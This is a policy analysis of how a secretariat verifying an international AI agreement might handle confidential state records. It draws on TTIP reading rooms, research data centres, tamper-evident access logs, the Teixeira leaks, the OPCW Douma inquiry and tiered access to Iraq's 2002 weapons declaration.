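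- information about a named state that the state has asked or agreed to make public.

Requests for anything else go to the Executive Council or the conference of all member states.

Information about a particular state needs that state's consent before publication, even after it is declassified. Suppose the classification on State A's chip register lapses after five years. The register still concerns State A, so it stays out of public view until State A agrees. A regional computing total drawn from twenty sites would count as general information, but if the total covers only State A's site, the secretariat should ask State A before publishing it.

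Requiring a state's consent works badly for findings, because State A would gladly let the secretariat announce that it complies but would be unlikely to agree to an announcement that it has cheated. If the finding is not marked confidential, the council or the conference can decide to publish it without State A's consent. If it is confidential, the OPCW's rules allow a limited release, for example to the UN Security Council when the Executive Council refers a case there. But the Director-General must seek State A's written consent, and the policy provides only that a state may not withhold consent to avoid its obligations. An AI agreement could avoid disputes over consent by stating in advance that the secretariat publishes every confirmed breach, with the technical details removed.

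The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish their risk assessments and independent auditors' reports every year. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes these documents as legalistic, long and often hard to understand. Scott and Jahangir's outlet, Tech Policy Press, therefore built a public library of them that an AI assistant can search, with references to the original pages. An AI secretariat should expect people to search its reports with AI assistants too. This will help State B's intelligence service as much as it helps a journalist who wants to compare ten years of regional totals. The secretariat's check on combinations of records would therefore have to include everything it has already published.

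### Pre-publication review and criticism

A secretariat that chooses its researchers and reads their papers before publication can keep criticism out of print. It could reject a critic's proposal as scientifically weak, or object to an embarrassing passage for going beyond "scientific achievements", the test the CTBTO applies to contractors' papers. Neither the contractor rules nor the vDEC conditions mention an appeal or require the CTBTO to publish its refusals.

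Blocking even a few papers could mislead readers. Suppose ten groups test the secretariat's method of estimating utilisation, and four find it unreliable. If the secretariat blocks three of those four papers, readers see one bad result out of seven instead of four out of ten. AI companies already have similar influence over outside assessments. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially affect the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information, and that the public rarely sees the contracts.

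The preview should stay, because researchers can reveal protected information by accident. For example, a graph of power use might include the one crash that identifies State A's site. But to object, the secretariat should have to point to a particular passage and name the protected record it exposes. It could not object to the sentence "the method was wrong in 30% of cases", because that exposes no record.

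The CTBTO's deadline for objections to contractors' papers is also worth copying. A paper counts as approved if the secretariat doesn't respond within five working days, so the secretariat can't block a paper by ignoring it. Automatic approval would not work for proposals, because it would release State A's readings whenever an official was slow. Instead, a panel of outside scientists could hear appeals, with a duty to give each applicant a reasoned answer within, say, sixty days. The secretariat could publish a yearly list of the proposals it refused, with reasons, so that anyone could see whether critics fared worse than others.

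Critics of the CTBTO can also use seismic stations run by universities and governments, so a seismologist whose proposal the organisation turned down could still test many of its claims. No outsider would have a second copy of State A's power log, so critics of an AI secretariat would depend much more on its goodwill. The auditor could reduce this dependence. If the secretariat insists that a passage would expose State A's site, the researcher could publish without it and send the full paper to the auditor, who can check the criticism against the log and tell the member states whether it is right.

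## Reading rooms, where records can be read but not taken away

A reading room is a supervised place, physical or virtual, where a person can read a record but can't take it away. It is a compromise between handing over a copy and refusing access. Suppose an inspector has photographed the inside of State A's data centre. State A doesn't want State B to have copies, and State B doesn't want to rely on the secretariat's description of the photographs. In a reading room, State B's official could study the photographs for two hours and leave with a few pages of notes.

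State A gives up less this way than by handing over a copy, which State B could pass to its own laboratories or examine again in ten years with better software. The official has only her notes and her memory, so the arrangement protects long, detailed records much better than short ones.

### The TTIP rooms

The European Union and the United States used reading rooms while negotiating the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP), a trade agreement they never concluded. The most sensitive papers were the "consolidated texts", which combined both sides' proposals for a chapter. At first, officials of EU governments could read these only in a European Commission building in Brussels or at American embassies. In December 2015 the United States agreed that each EU country could open a reading room in one of its ministries and admit members of parliament. One reason was that national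 parliaments might have to ratify the agreement, according to *TTIP reading rooms in EU Member States* (2016), a note by the European Parliament's research service (EPRS).

The Council of the EU's *Improving access of Member States to certain classified documents* (2015) contains the common rules. The documents it covers were marked EU Restricted, the lowest of the EU's four classification levels, with a separate condition that people could read them only in a reading room. An AI secretariat could attach the same condition to any record without raising its classification.

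The European Parliament had its own room in Brussels, with similar rules in the European Parliament's *Specific modalities for the consultation of TTIP non-consolidated and consolidated documents* (2015). A visit went roughly like this:

1. The visitor booked a time. The Parliament's room allowed up to two hours, first come, first served.
2. A security officer checked her identification and entered her name, employer, arrival time and chosen documents in a logbook.
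3. The visitor, who had already had a security briefing, signed a promise to protect the texts. She left her phone and other devices in a locker outside.
4. She read from watermarked paper, or on a computer with no network, printer or working USB ports. The officer stayed in the room throughout.
5. She could take handwritten notes away with her if they didn't amount to a copy. The Parliament supplied watermarked paper for them.
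6. As she left, the Parliament's staff checked that she had returned every document complete, and wrote down the time.

Neither set of rules required anyone to read the notes, so the limit on copying depended on the visitor's honesty and how closely the officer was watching. An AI secretariat could inspect notes at the door, but State B might object because its official's notes would reveal its suspicions.

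The TTIP reading room in the German economy ministry opened to members of parliament on 1 February 2016. It had eight places and was open twice a day for two hours, as Correctiv reported in *35 square meters of transparency* (2016). Katja Kipping, in *What I didn't read in the TTIP reading room*, described her visit the next day. She had two hours for about 300 pages, or 24 seconds a page. The texts were in English only, and she couldn't use translation software because she had no internet connection. She also couldn't bring a trade lawyer, even one with security clearance, so she could read a clause without knowing how a court might apply it.

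Green MPs complained that they couldn't bring their staff, although the European Parliament admitted authorised staff to its room. The government replied in the Deutscher Bundestag's *TTIP* (2016) that MPs could bring their own papers, ask for an interpreter and put technical questions to ministry officials. This helped somewhat, but the officials worked for a minister who was promoting the agreement. Three Green MPs challenged the ban on vetted staff in court. In *Dröge and Others v Commission* (2017), the EU's General Court dismissed the case as inadmissible without deciding whether the ban was lawful.

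Austria's economy minister, Mitterlehner (2016), told his parliament in *TTIP Leseraum im Wirtschaftsministerium* that visitors could afterwards share a general assessment of the texts but not quote them. Kipping got around such limits by listing what she had *not* read, including anything to support the German minister's claim that small firms would benefit. The drafters of an AI agreement should expect diplomats to do the same. If State B's official announced that she had seen nothing to prove State A's compliance, State A could hardly answer her without publishing the record.

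On 2 May 2016, three months after the Berlin room opened, Greenpeace (2016) published 248 pages of TTIP documents. Negotiators and officials also had access to the texts, so the leak may not have come from the rooms. Kipping had noticed misspellings such as "teh" and suspected that they were there to identify the source of a leak. Greenpeace had a similar suspicion and said in *Leaked text shows attempts to undermine EU environment and health protection laws* that it had retyped the text to remove possible traces. A mark made by changing a number would survive retyping, but a secretariat that altered State A's readings to trace leaks would be giving State B false data.

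The United States had allowed the rooms on a trial basis and could withdraw its texts from any or all of them after a leak. If State A had the same power, one careless reader from State B could cause every other member to lose access.

### Queues and large missions

An AI agreement might have 190 member states. If its reading room had eight desks and four two-hour slots a day, it could take

8 × 4 = 32 visits a day

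and every state could visit once within six working days. One visit is enough for a short record only. If an incident report runs to 300 pages and a careful reader takes two minutes a page, she needs ten hours, or five visits. The table compares this with the TTIP rooms, assuming that every slot is full and everyone entitled to a visit wants one.

| Room | Capacity | Visits needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
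| European Parliament, normally one reader at a time | 18 visits a week | 751, one for each member | About 42 weeks |
| Berlin, eight places and two slots a day | 16 visits a day | About 630, one for each member of the Bundestag | 40 working days |
| AI agreement, short record | 32 visits a day | 190, one for each state | 6 working days |
| AI agreement, 300-page report | 32 visits a day | 950, five for each state | 30 working days |

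Real demand may be far lower. According to the Niedersächsischer Landtag's *Hat die Landesregierung die Dokumente über das Transatlantische Freihandelsabkommen (TTIP) gelesen?* (2016), only one minister from the German state of Lower Saxony used the Berlin room, and only once, for about 105 minutes. But after a serious AI incident, many governments would want the same file in the same week.

Small states would wait longest. A government with five accredited diplomats in the secretariat's city could book five desks, give each reader sixty pages and finish the report in one slot. A government with one diplomat there would need five slots, and a government with none would have to fly somebody in. The larger team could also write down more of the report, then combine its notes and analyse them by computer at home, so a ban on software inside the room would hinder the small delegation more.

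The readers' skills matter as much as their number. An engineer who has built data centres will notice things in a site plan that a generalist diplomat won't, and a diplomat working in her third language will read slowly and may misunderstand what she reads.

Some of these problems are easy to fix. The secretariat could allot desk hours to states instead of individual readers, and let each state bring a cleared specialist and an interpreter. It could also install offline translation software on the room's computers, so the record stays in the room. Travel is harder to fix if there is only one room.

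### Records that stay with their owner

In another version of the reading room, the records stay with the party they describe. Under the OPCW's rules, the plans and photographs that inspectors read at a plant can stay locked up there if nobody needs them elsewhere. The plant's inspection agreement also covers how the plant stores them. A state's national authority, the office that deals with the OPCW, may hold some documents too. Both places should meet the OPCW secretariat's own minimum storage standards as far as practicable.

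Nobody can steal a plan from the secretariat if the secretariat has no copy. But the owner could change the plan between visits. To detect this, an AI secretariat could keep a cryptographic hash, a kind of checksum that is very hard to forge, for each file at State A's site. At the next visit, the inspector would recalculate each hash and compare it with the secretariat's. A match wouldn't prove that the original plan was accurate, but she could check that by walking through the building. She still couldn't compare State A's plan side by side with State C's, because each would be in its own cabinet.

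Article 78 of the EU's AI Act has a comparable rule for a narrow group of systems. When a police, immigration or asylum authority is the provider of certain high-risk AI systems, the technical documentation stays on its premises. Regulators with the right security clearance can see it immediately on request, but they can also obtain a copy, so the rule protects the documents less than a reading room would.

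When information goes outside the organisation, the OPCW's policy allows for temporary access or display on a screen only. Either would let an outside expert answer one question about a site plan without keeping a copy.

### Research data centres and the Five Safes

Unlike the TTIP visitors, who only had to read, researchers who use confidential statistics need to do calculations. Research data centres let them run software on the records, and the centres check the results before anything leaves. Many centres use a framework called the Five Safes, which grew out of a 2003 proposal for a virtual centre at the UK's Office for National Statistics. Statistical offices in Britain, Australia and New Zealand have used it, according to *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (2025). The middle column below follows the definitions in the UK Data Service's *What is the Five Safes framework*. The last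 column applies them to State B's doubt about the secretariat's 40% utilisation figure.

| Dimension | In a research data centre | For State B's check on State A |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | The data's owners approve the research as being for the public good | State B names the one figure it wants to test |
| Safe people | Researchers have training and authorisation | An accredited analyst from State B |
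| Safe settings | A secure laboratory prevents unauthorised use | A terminal that runs programs but can't export files |
| Safe data | Staff treat the data to protect confidentiality | Power readings for the disputed ninety days only |
| Safe outputs | Staff screen results before release | One utilisation figure and its margin of error |

At OpenSAFELY, a British platform for research on patient records, researchers apply disclosure controls to their own results, then two trained checkers review the results. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) describes a common rule of thumb that sets a minimum number of observations behind any figure. The checkers should be independent of the analyst and apply such rules with judgement.

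A minimum count works for medical research because the researcher wants averages, and an average over many patients hides each of them. State B wants to know about one site, so its result would fail any such rule. Checkers of AI data would need a different test, perhaps whether the output answers the approved question in as few digits as possible. "38%" would pass, but a figure with fifteen decimal places might have part of the power log hidden in its digits, so the checkers should round it. They should also examine any AI model trained inside the centre before it leaves, as one set of recommendations cited in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* advises.

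UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on more than 500,000 people, gave researchers a virtual reading room but lagged behind best practice in checking what they exported, according to HDR UK's *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident*. In April 2026, it found data exported from the platform on sale on Chinese shopping sites, BioNews reported in *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations*. UK Biobank (2026) called this a serious breach of its agreement with the research institutions involved, which shows that forbidding researchers to pass data on is a poor substitute for checking what they export.

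A virtual room also has no security officer, so State B's analyst could film the screen with a phone in her own office. If State A's log scrolled past at ten readings a second, she could film all 129,600 readings in 3.6 hours and use software to turn the video back into numbers.

British data centres have partly addressed the problem of distance with SafePods, small standardised rooms with door controls and security cameras. According to the University of Bath, a SafePod holds no data, and the researcher works through a secure terminal connected to a distant data centre. The SafePod Network's *Booking Terms and Conditions* require her to bring an original passport or driving licence. The University of Nottingham says that access to secure data usually involved regular long-distance travel, which local rooms were meant to reduce. An AI secretariat could put similar rooms in a dozen cities,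 which would shorten the journey for a small state's analyst and keep the data on the secretariat's servers.

### Which AI records suit a room

Site plans and inspection photographs suit a supervised reading room best, because a specialist can judge them by eye and few people could reproduce the measurements from memory. Full incident reports also suit it, because every member would already have received the early alert.

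A power log doesn't suit a reading room without software. At one reading a second, State B's official would need 36 hours, or eighteen visits, to look at every number once, without calculating anything. The chip register has the same problem, because finding duplicate serial numbers is best done by computer. If State A agreed to show either record, a terminal with analysis software and a check on outputs would be the right place for it.

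A reading room cannot protect a record that is short enough to memorise. Even with her phone locked away, an official can remember the name in a whistleblower's report, or the size below which the secretariat ignores a discrepancy. The secretariat should show her such a record only if it would also trust her with a copy.

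## Access logs, their audit, and what follows a breach

The TTIP reading rooms kept a logbook of who came in and which documents they asked to see. An AI secretariat would need a similar access log, recording who opened each file it holds and when, wherever they read it. The log can't stop an authorised reader from misusing a file, but it can show afterwards who had the opportunity. Readers may also behave better if they know that somebody checks it.

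### What the log must record

The OPCW's policy requires the secretariat to record which staff members have had access to a confidential item, with the date and time, and to keep that record. For Highly Protected items, staff must also be able to find out who currently has the item. Copying one normally requires a senior colleague's registered consent, and every copy gets a number. Spare copies go back to a filing clerk, who files or destroys them and records which. When the secretariat gives confidential information to a state, it records the transfer, and for the two higher classifications it also records how many copies it made and who received each one.

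On computers, the log must also cover changes to system settings, because someone who can change the settings may be able to switch the log off. The policy also calls for the Office of Internal Oversight to regularly audit who has opened confidential files.

These rules don't require the log to include why somebody opened a record. An entry showing that analyst 12 opened State A's power log at 09:00 looks the same whether she was preparing the quarterly estimate or was just curious. If supervisors open a case for each piece of work, as the need-to-know rule would require, the software can add the case number to every entry, and the auditor can focus on entries that match no open case. If 300 people each open 30 records a day, nobody can check all 9,000 entries by hand, but if one in a thousand matches no open case, the auditor has only nine to ask about.

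### Making the log hard to alter

An administrator who leaks a file may also be able to delete the log entry that shows he opened it. The usual defence is to link the entries with hashes, which are short digital fingerprints. The computer calculates each hash from the new entry and the previous hash, so changing one entry alters every later hash.

A toy version with three entries shows how this works. Write each entry as the hour followed by the reader's two-digit number, so that reader 12 at nine o'clock becomes 912. To get the fingerprint, add seven times the previous fingerprint and keep the last three digits. The first entry has no predecessor, so the calculation starts from zero:

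912 + 7 × 0 = 912, fingerprint 912

1145 + 7 × 912 = 7529, fingerprint 529

1612 + 7 × 529 = 5315, fingerprint 315

Now an administrator replaces reader 45 with reader 33 in the second entry.

| Entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Reader 12 at 09:00 | 912 | 912 |
| Reader 45 at 11:00, changed to reader 33 | 529 | 517 |
| Reader 12 at 16:00 | 315 | 231 |

Anyone who wrote down 315 at the end of the day can see that something is wrong. With this toy rule, the administrator could still avoid detection by also changing reader 12 to reader 96 in the last entry, which brings the result back to 315. Real hash functions produce much longer fingerprints, and nobody knows a practical way to find an entry that yields a chosen fingerprint.

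The altered log is still internally consistent. If the administrator recalculates everything from the second entry onward and nobody outside has kept the number 315, the forgery will go undetected. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, therefore assume that the log's keeper may be dishonest and that outside auditors hold the fingerprints. The auditors must also compare fingerprints, because a dishonest keeper could show State A one history and State B another. The scheme fails only if every auditor who holds the relevant fingerprints is corrupt or careless.

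The secretariat of an AI agreement could send the latest fingerprint of the log to five member states every hour, including at least two rivals. The states could not learn from it who read what. An administrator could still rewrite entries made since the last fingerprint was sent, so a shorter interval would be safer.

Checking a long chain is slow because the auditor has to work through every entry between two fingerprints. A hash tree is faster. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, uses such trees. Its *Verifiable data structures* explains one with four records. The computer hashes each record, hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those two results together to get a single "tree head". To prove that record 3 is in the log, the keeper supplies record 3, the hash of record 4 and the joint hash of records 1 and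 2. The auditor recalculates the tree head from these and compares it with her copy, without seeing the other three records.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of a million entries contains about twenty hashes. When Crosby and Wallach tested a tree on 80 million events, the proof for one event took 3 kilobytes, whereas a chain might have needed 800 megabytes. Their prototype added 1,750 events a second on one processor core, so it could have handled the secretariat's 9,000 daily entries in about five seconds.

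With a tree, State A could confirm that an entry about its own power log was still there without reading the entries about State C. But log entries are easy to guess. With 300 readers, 1,440 minutes in a day and 1,000 records, there are only 432 million possible entries, and State A could hash them on an ordinary computer until one matched. To prevent this, the secretariat would have to add a long random number to each entry before hashing it. Crosby and Wallach leave the secrecy of entries to other tools, most likely encryption.

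None of this ensures that an entry is true or complete. If the software shows a record without logging the access, the tree will protect a log that is missing an entry. The software should therefore write the entry before it displays the record.

### Whether logs change behaviour

Hospitals have a similar problem, because staff who can open patients' files sometimes look up people they know. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports a trial at a large academic medical centre. From January to July 2018, the centre's monitoring system flagged 444 employees who had opened files without authority. The hospital emailed 219 of them on the night they were flagged. The email said the hospital had identified them as having opened a patient's record with no known work-related purpose, and that this was a privacy violation.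 The other 225 received no email, and nobody faced discipline until the trial was over.

During the trial, 4 (2%) of the employees who received the email opened files without authority again, compared with 90 (40%) of those who did not receive it. Those 90 employees did so another 326 times in total.

The hospital had logged both groups, but the log alone did little to restrain the 225. The deterrent was a quick message showing that somebody was reading the log. An AI secretariat that kept perfect logs but audited them once a year might therefore deter few people.

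The trial has some weaknesses. The article describes it as nonrandomized but also says that the warned employees were "randomly selected", and the trial's registration, MedPath's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*, calls it randomized. The lead sponsor was Protenus, which sells monitoring software to hospitals, and one of the three authors is its chief executive, as Protenus' *JAMA Open Network Article* states. Chance can't explain a gap between 2% and 40%, but a replication by researchers with no financial interest in the result would be welcome.

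It is also unclear how far the result applies to espionage. In 313 of the 326 repeat violations, the employee went back to the same patient's file, which looks like curiosity about a particular person. A spy in the secretariat would have stronger motives and might respond to a warning by being more careful instead of stopping.

The leaks by Jack Teixeira, a young computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, show what can happen with a determined reader. He maintained classified computer systems and so could read the intelligence on them, much like the technician who asked to open State A's power log to test a backup. According to the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023), the FBI believed that he began posting secrets on the chat platform Discord as early as February 2022. His colleagues noticed something wrong four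 times:

- In July or August 2022 somebody saw him reading intelligence reports. His supervisor heard about it but wrote nothing down.
- On 15 September he copied something onto a sticky note. A colleague told him to shred it, and nobody checked that he did. He received an order to stop looking at material he had no need to know.
- On 25 October he asked such detailed questions at a briefing that those present wondered where he had got his information. He received a second order to stop.
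- On 30 January 2023 a colleague saw him reading intelligence again. Security officials then received a much milder version of events, without the written memos.

The FBI arrested him on 13 April 2023, 210 days after the sticky note, and he pleaded guilty the following year. The inspector general found that three people had deliberately failed to report what they knew, and that some in the unit feared security officials might "overreact". If any of the three had spoken up, the leaks might have ended several months earlier. The Air National Guard later disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023).

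Teixeira received sterner warnings than the hospital staff did, and in person, but he carried on. A warning may be enough for a curious employee, but the useful response to someone who ignores it is to take away their access. The unit's warnings also went to supervisors who had reasons to keep the matter quiet. An AI secretariat could send every alert directly to the auditor as well as the supervisor. It could also suspend a reader's access automatically after they open records a second time without explanation, until someone outside their team has investigated.

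### What a log misses

Teixeira's unit had no controls to monitor what people printed, and night-shift staff could spend hours alone. He reportedly worried that someone would catch him transcribing documents at work, so he took them home and photographed them. A better log would have recorded the printing, but not the photographs or what a reader remembers.

When people share an account, the access log attributes one person's activity to another. The OPCW requires each employee to log on and off so that nobody can gain access in a colleague's name. In Teixeira's wing, people did not always lock their terminals when they left their desks, so anyone passing could have read a file under someone else's name. Hardware keys and screens that lock after a minute would help, though users would find them somewhat inconvenient.

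The largest gap in the log is what happens to a record after it leaves the secretariat. Suppose State B receives three numbered copies of State A's declaration. The log shows the delivery but not who reads the copies afterward, even if 200 officials do. Under the OPCW's policy, a state must on request name the individuals who have received confidential information, but the state compiles that list itself. A government that had passed a copy to its own AI laboratory would probably leave the laboratory off the list.

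Records can also leak from an outside body that works for the organisation. According to Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious*, a blog article about the OPCW's critics, Russia secretly obtained a Swiss laboratory's report on samples from the 2018 poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then quoted from the report at a news conference. The laboratory works for the OPCW, but a log of files opened at the OPCW's headquarters would not record someone taking a copy in Switzerland.

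### The breach procedure

The OPCW's policy defines a breach of confidentiality broadly. Any unauthorised disclosure counts, whatever the person intended and whatever came of it. Ignoring the handling rules is also an offence if it creates a clear risk of disclosure, even when nothing leaks. The procedure has four steps:

1. Investigation. The Director-General must promptly open one if there is sufficient indication of a violation, or if a member state alleges a breach. A senior official may do the work.
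2. Interim action. If the evidence points to a serving employee, the Director-General can deny that person access to files, suspend pay or, in a serious case, suspend the employee.
3. Report. The full version goes only to those directly involved. Any state can ask for a version without the confidential details. If the investigation takes more than three months, the Director-General should report on progress.
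4. Response. Serving staff face disciplinary measures. Former staff can receive a written censure, a ban on future employment or a loss of financial benefits. After a serious breach, the Director-General may waive a person's immunity so that a national court can try the case.

If a state appears responsible, it must help resolve the matter and take appropriate legal action at home. The Director-General can also ask the Executive Council for further action, but the policy lists no penalties for states comparable to those for former staff.

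A Confidentiality Commission of 20 people, four from each of five world regions, handles disputes between a state and the organisation. States nominate the members, but they serve in a personal capacity. The commission first tries to mediate. If that fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations. It can issue a binding decision only when two states in a dispute have agreed to accept one.

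The annex to the convention adds that the organisation is not liable for breaches by its staff. If an AI agreement copied that clause and an employee sold State A's training code, State A could not claim its losses from the secretariat. Making the secretariat liable might not help much, since one with an ordinary budget could hardly pay for a stolen frontier model. Leaving the code at the site avoids this problem because the secretariat then holds no copy for an employee to sell.

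### The Douma inquiry

The OPCW's best-known use of this procedure followed an attack on the Syrian town of Douma on 7 April 2018. In March 2019 an OPCW fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Syria denied responsibility. In May 2019 a group critical of Western policy published an internal OPCW engineering assessment that two gas cylinders at the scene had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. If that was right, the case against the Syrian government was much weaker.

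The Director-General, Fernando Arias, opened an investigation in July and put the Deputy Director-General, Odette Melono, in charge. Melono (2020) told member states in *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General* that two outside investigators assisted her. They interviewed 29 people. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) presents their findings and refers to the two former officials concerned as Inspectors A and B.

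Inspector A, who wrote the assessment, had helped the mission in Syria without being a member of it. After the team leader told him not to contact outsiders, he enlisted university professors and gave them a USB drive. He said it held only public material, but investigators found Highly Protected documents and images on it. He also showed his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to know its contents. Inspector B belonged to the mission but never left its command post in Damascus. After his contract ended in August 2018, he kept discussing Highly Protected information with staff, some of whom had no need to know it.

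The investigators judged the breaches deliberate and serious. They could not establish who had given the assessment to the website. Both men refused to cooperate, and Inspector A would not name everyone he had shown it to.

An access log would probably not have caught Inspector A early. His superiors had assigned him to inventory the Highly Protected information on the cylinders, so he had a good reason to open those files. The published report mentions e-mail records and "other electronic evidence", which may have included logs, but it was the USB drive that showed what he had passed on.

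The two sides give very different accounts of the rest. Arias said that the men were "not whistle-blowers" but people who "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence", the Daily Herald (2020) reported. The OPCW stressed that the mission did most of its analysis after both had stopped working on it. Consortium News' *New Leaks Shatter OPCW's Attacks on Douma Whistleblowers* (2020), from a site that firmly supports the inspectors, argues that the inquiry attacked their credibility to avoid their objections. It cites leaked documents in which inspectors complained that senior officials had excluded them and distorted evidence. A former inspector told a meeting in New York that the team had had serious misgivings about whether a chemical attack had occurred, according to a document circulated by the United Nations (2020). He, too, said that he was not a whistleblower, and he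 asked for science and engineering to settle the matter.

Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019) reviews the first leaked papers and describes them as showing signs of the normal, healthy argument that goes into any difficult report. In January 2023 a separate OPCW team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders. This finding supports the mission's conclusion, though critics would answer that it comes from the same organisation.

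The inquiry had to decide whether two people had broken confidentiality rules, and on the published evidence, they had broken them. A confidentiality investigation can't settle whether Inspector A was right about the cylinders, but the report commented on that question by calling his assessment a personal document based on incomplete information. Readers who already distrusted the OPCW could take this as an attempt to discredit a dissenter, especially since the Director-General had both published the disputed findings and ordered the inquiry. Syria, whose government was accused of the attack, sent formal questions about the investigation and asked the OPCW to publish them on its website (Syrian Mission to the OPCW, 2020).

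The remedies were extra training, a yearly declaration by each employee and a review of the rules. None of these gives a dissenting inspector a body that would hear the objection. The Confidentiality Commission would not have helped either, because it hears disputes that involve states.

An AI secretariat should expect a similar case. Suppose an analyst is convinced that the 40% utilisation figure for State A's chips is too high, and her superiors publish it anyway. If she can only stay silent or leak, she may eventually leak. She should be able to take the power log and her calculation to the outside auditor, as a researcher could with a passage the secretariat had blocked. The same auditor, or another body that does not answer to the head of the secretariat, should investigate leaks that embarrass the secretariat.

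### The IAEA and Iran

In a confidential report to member states of 31 May 2025, which Reuters saw, the IAEA cited "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents, according to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, called this a bad step. Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025) reported that he said the incident dated back several years.

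In its official reply, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran rejects paragraph 60 of the report as slander without proof and demands that the agency withdraw the accusations in it. The reply doesn't repeat what the paragraph said, but the paragraph probably concerned the documents. Most of Iran's complaints are about information the agency received. Iran objects that the agency relied on photographs and papers from Israel, which Iran calls fabricated.

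Iran has also accused the agency of passing confidential documents to Israel, according to the encyclopedia article *Iran's disclosure of confidential IAEA documents*. The official reply of 3 June does not include that accusation, so there is less evidence that the accusation is Iran's formal position.

A good access log would help investigate both accusations, but it would not settle either. If State A claimed that the secretariat had leaked its chip register to State B, an auditor could list everyone who had opened the register and check each opening against a case. This might identify the culprit, but if every entry looked proper, the auditor still could not prove that nobody had photographed a screen, and State A could go on believing that somebody had.

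### Who may read the log

The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) notes that the documents Iran obtained reportedly included questions inspectors planned to ask on coming visits. A government that knows the questions can prepare its answers or move equipment. An access log can reveal similar information. If State B's officials open the plan of State A's data centre five times in a week, they probably suspect something there, and if the secretariat's inspection planners do so, a visit is likely.

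State A still has a fair claim to know who reads its records. The secretariat could meet most of that claim by sending State A a list of the staff who opened its files, after a six-month delay, and withholding entries connected with an investigation until it closes. The list would never include other governments' queries. Even a monthly count without names would be risky, because if the count jumped from two openings to thirty, State A would learn almost as much as it would from a name.

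The auditor needs the whole log, including the queries that State A never sees, and could tell State A if she found improper access. The administrators who run the log don't need to be able to read it. They could store encrypted entries that only the auditor can decrypt, and the system would log each decryption.

State B could also keep the log from showing what it is looking for. If every member receives the data, State B could download all of it each quarter and search its own copy. A hundred numbers for each of a hundred sites is only 10,000 numbers. This doesn't work for a site plan in a reading room, where State B's official has to ask for the file. She could request ten plans to hide which one she wanted. But she would have to spend some time on the other nine to make this convincing, and a small delegation has few desk hours to spare.

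## When some states see more than others

On 7 December 2002 Iraq gave UN officials the declaration of its weapons programmes that the Security Council had demanded. It ran to 11,807 pages, plus 352 pages of supplements and a stack of computer disks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Few to See Full Iraqi Report*. The Council's 15 members had to decide whether Iraq was telling the truth. The five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) had the complete text within about three days. The ten elected members received an edited version of about 3,500 pages on 17 December.

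Tiering by state means giving different member states different access to the same data. The council adopted it after dropping its first plan. Preston (2002) reported in the New York Times that all 15 members had agreed to wait 7 to 10 days while UN experts removed anything that could help somebody build a nuclear weapon. The United States then decided not to wait and won over the other four permanent members. Colombia, which held the council's presidency that month, had the chief weapons inspector, Hans Blix, give the Americans a copy, which they copied for the other four. Most of the elected members went along, some very reluctantly.

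### The argument from nuclear weapons

American officials argued that the five permanent members already had nuclear weapons and so would learn nothing dangerous from the full text. The elected members had no nuclear weapons, and as parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty they faced legal limits on receiving weapons data. Export controls can be a similar legal reason for withholding data. The council's president said only the permanent members were equipped to assess the risks in the document, according to PBS NewsHour's *Iraq Disputes U.N. Decision, Inspections Intensify* (2002). Iraq had also warned that publishing details of its research would be risky.

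The danger was real, since the table of contents listed a 30-page section on separating isotopes by laser, a way of enriching uranium. The IAEA edited the nuclear part. According to its *Preliminary Analysis of the Nuclear-Related "Currently Accurate, Full and Complete Declaration"*, it removed information about weapons technology and Iraq's attempts to develop it, along with anything that could serve as a shopping list for sensitive equipment. The agency said it had cut as little as it safely could.

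But the nuclear part was only about 2,100 pages long, and the elected members' version was some 8,500 pages shorter than the original. Even if the editors removed every nuclear page, they must have cut at least 6,400 pages from the parts on chemical and biological weapons and missiles. The claim that nuclear powers already know how to build nuclear weapons therefore explains at most a quarter of the cuts, and having a nuclear arsenal is a poor reason to trust a government with a chapter on nerve agents.

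It doesn't make a government discreet, either. The Los Angeles Times reported that during that autumn's negotiations, someone saw a Russian diplomat hand an Iraqi diplomat a draft resolution meant only for the council.

### The objections of Norway and Syria

Norway's foreign minister, Jan Petersen, objected to his country's treatment as a "second-class country", and Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, called the American handling of the Iraqi dossier unfortunate, according to MEED's *Ignoring UN protests, US takes control of Iraqi dossier* (2002). Syria sent its edited copy back. Syria's deputy ambassador said it would take a full copy or nothing, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

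Syria's ambassador attended the council's meeting on 19 December but did not take part. UN News' *Security Council decides to hold further talks on Iraqi arms dossier* reports him saying that Syria could not evaluate a text it had not seen in full or be party to conclusions about it. Syria was sympathetic to Iraq and might have found another reason to stay out. Norway was an American ally, so its complaint is better evidence that the arrangement itself caused offence.

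After the meeting, the American ambassador accused Iraq of "material omissions". None of the ten elected members could tell from its own copy whether Iraq had omitted a passage or the editors had removed it.

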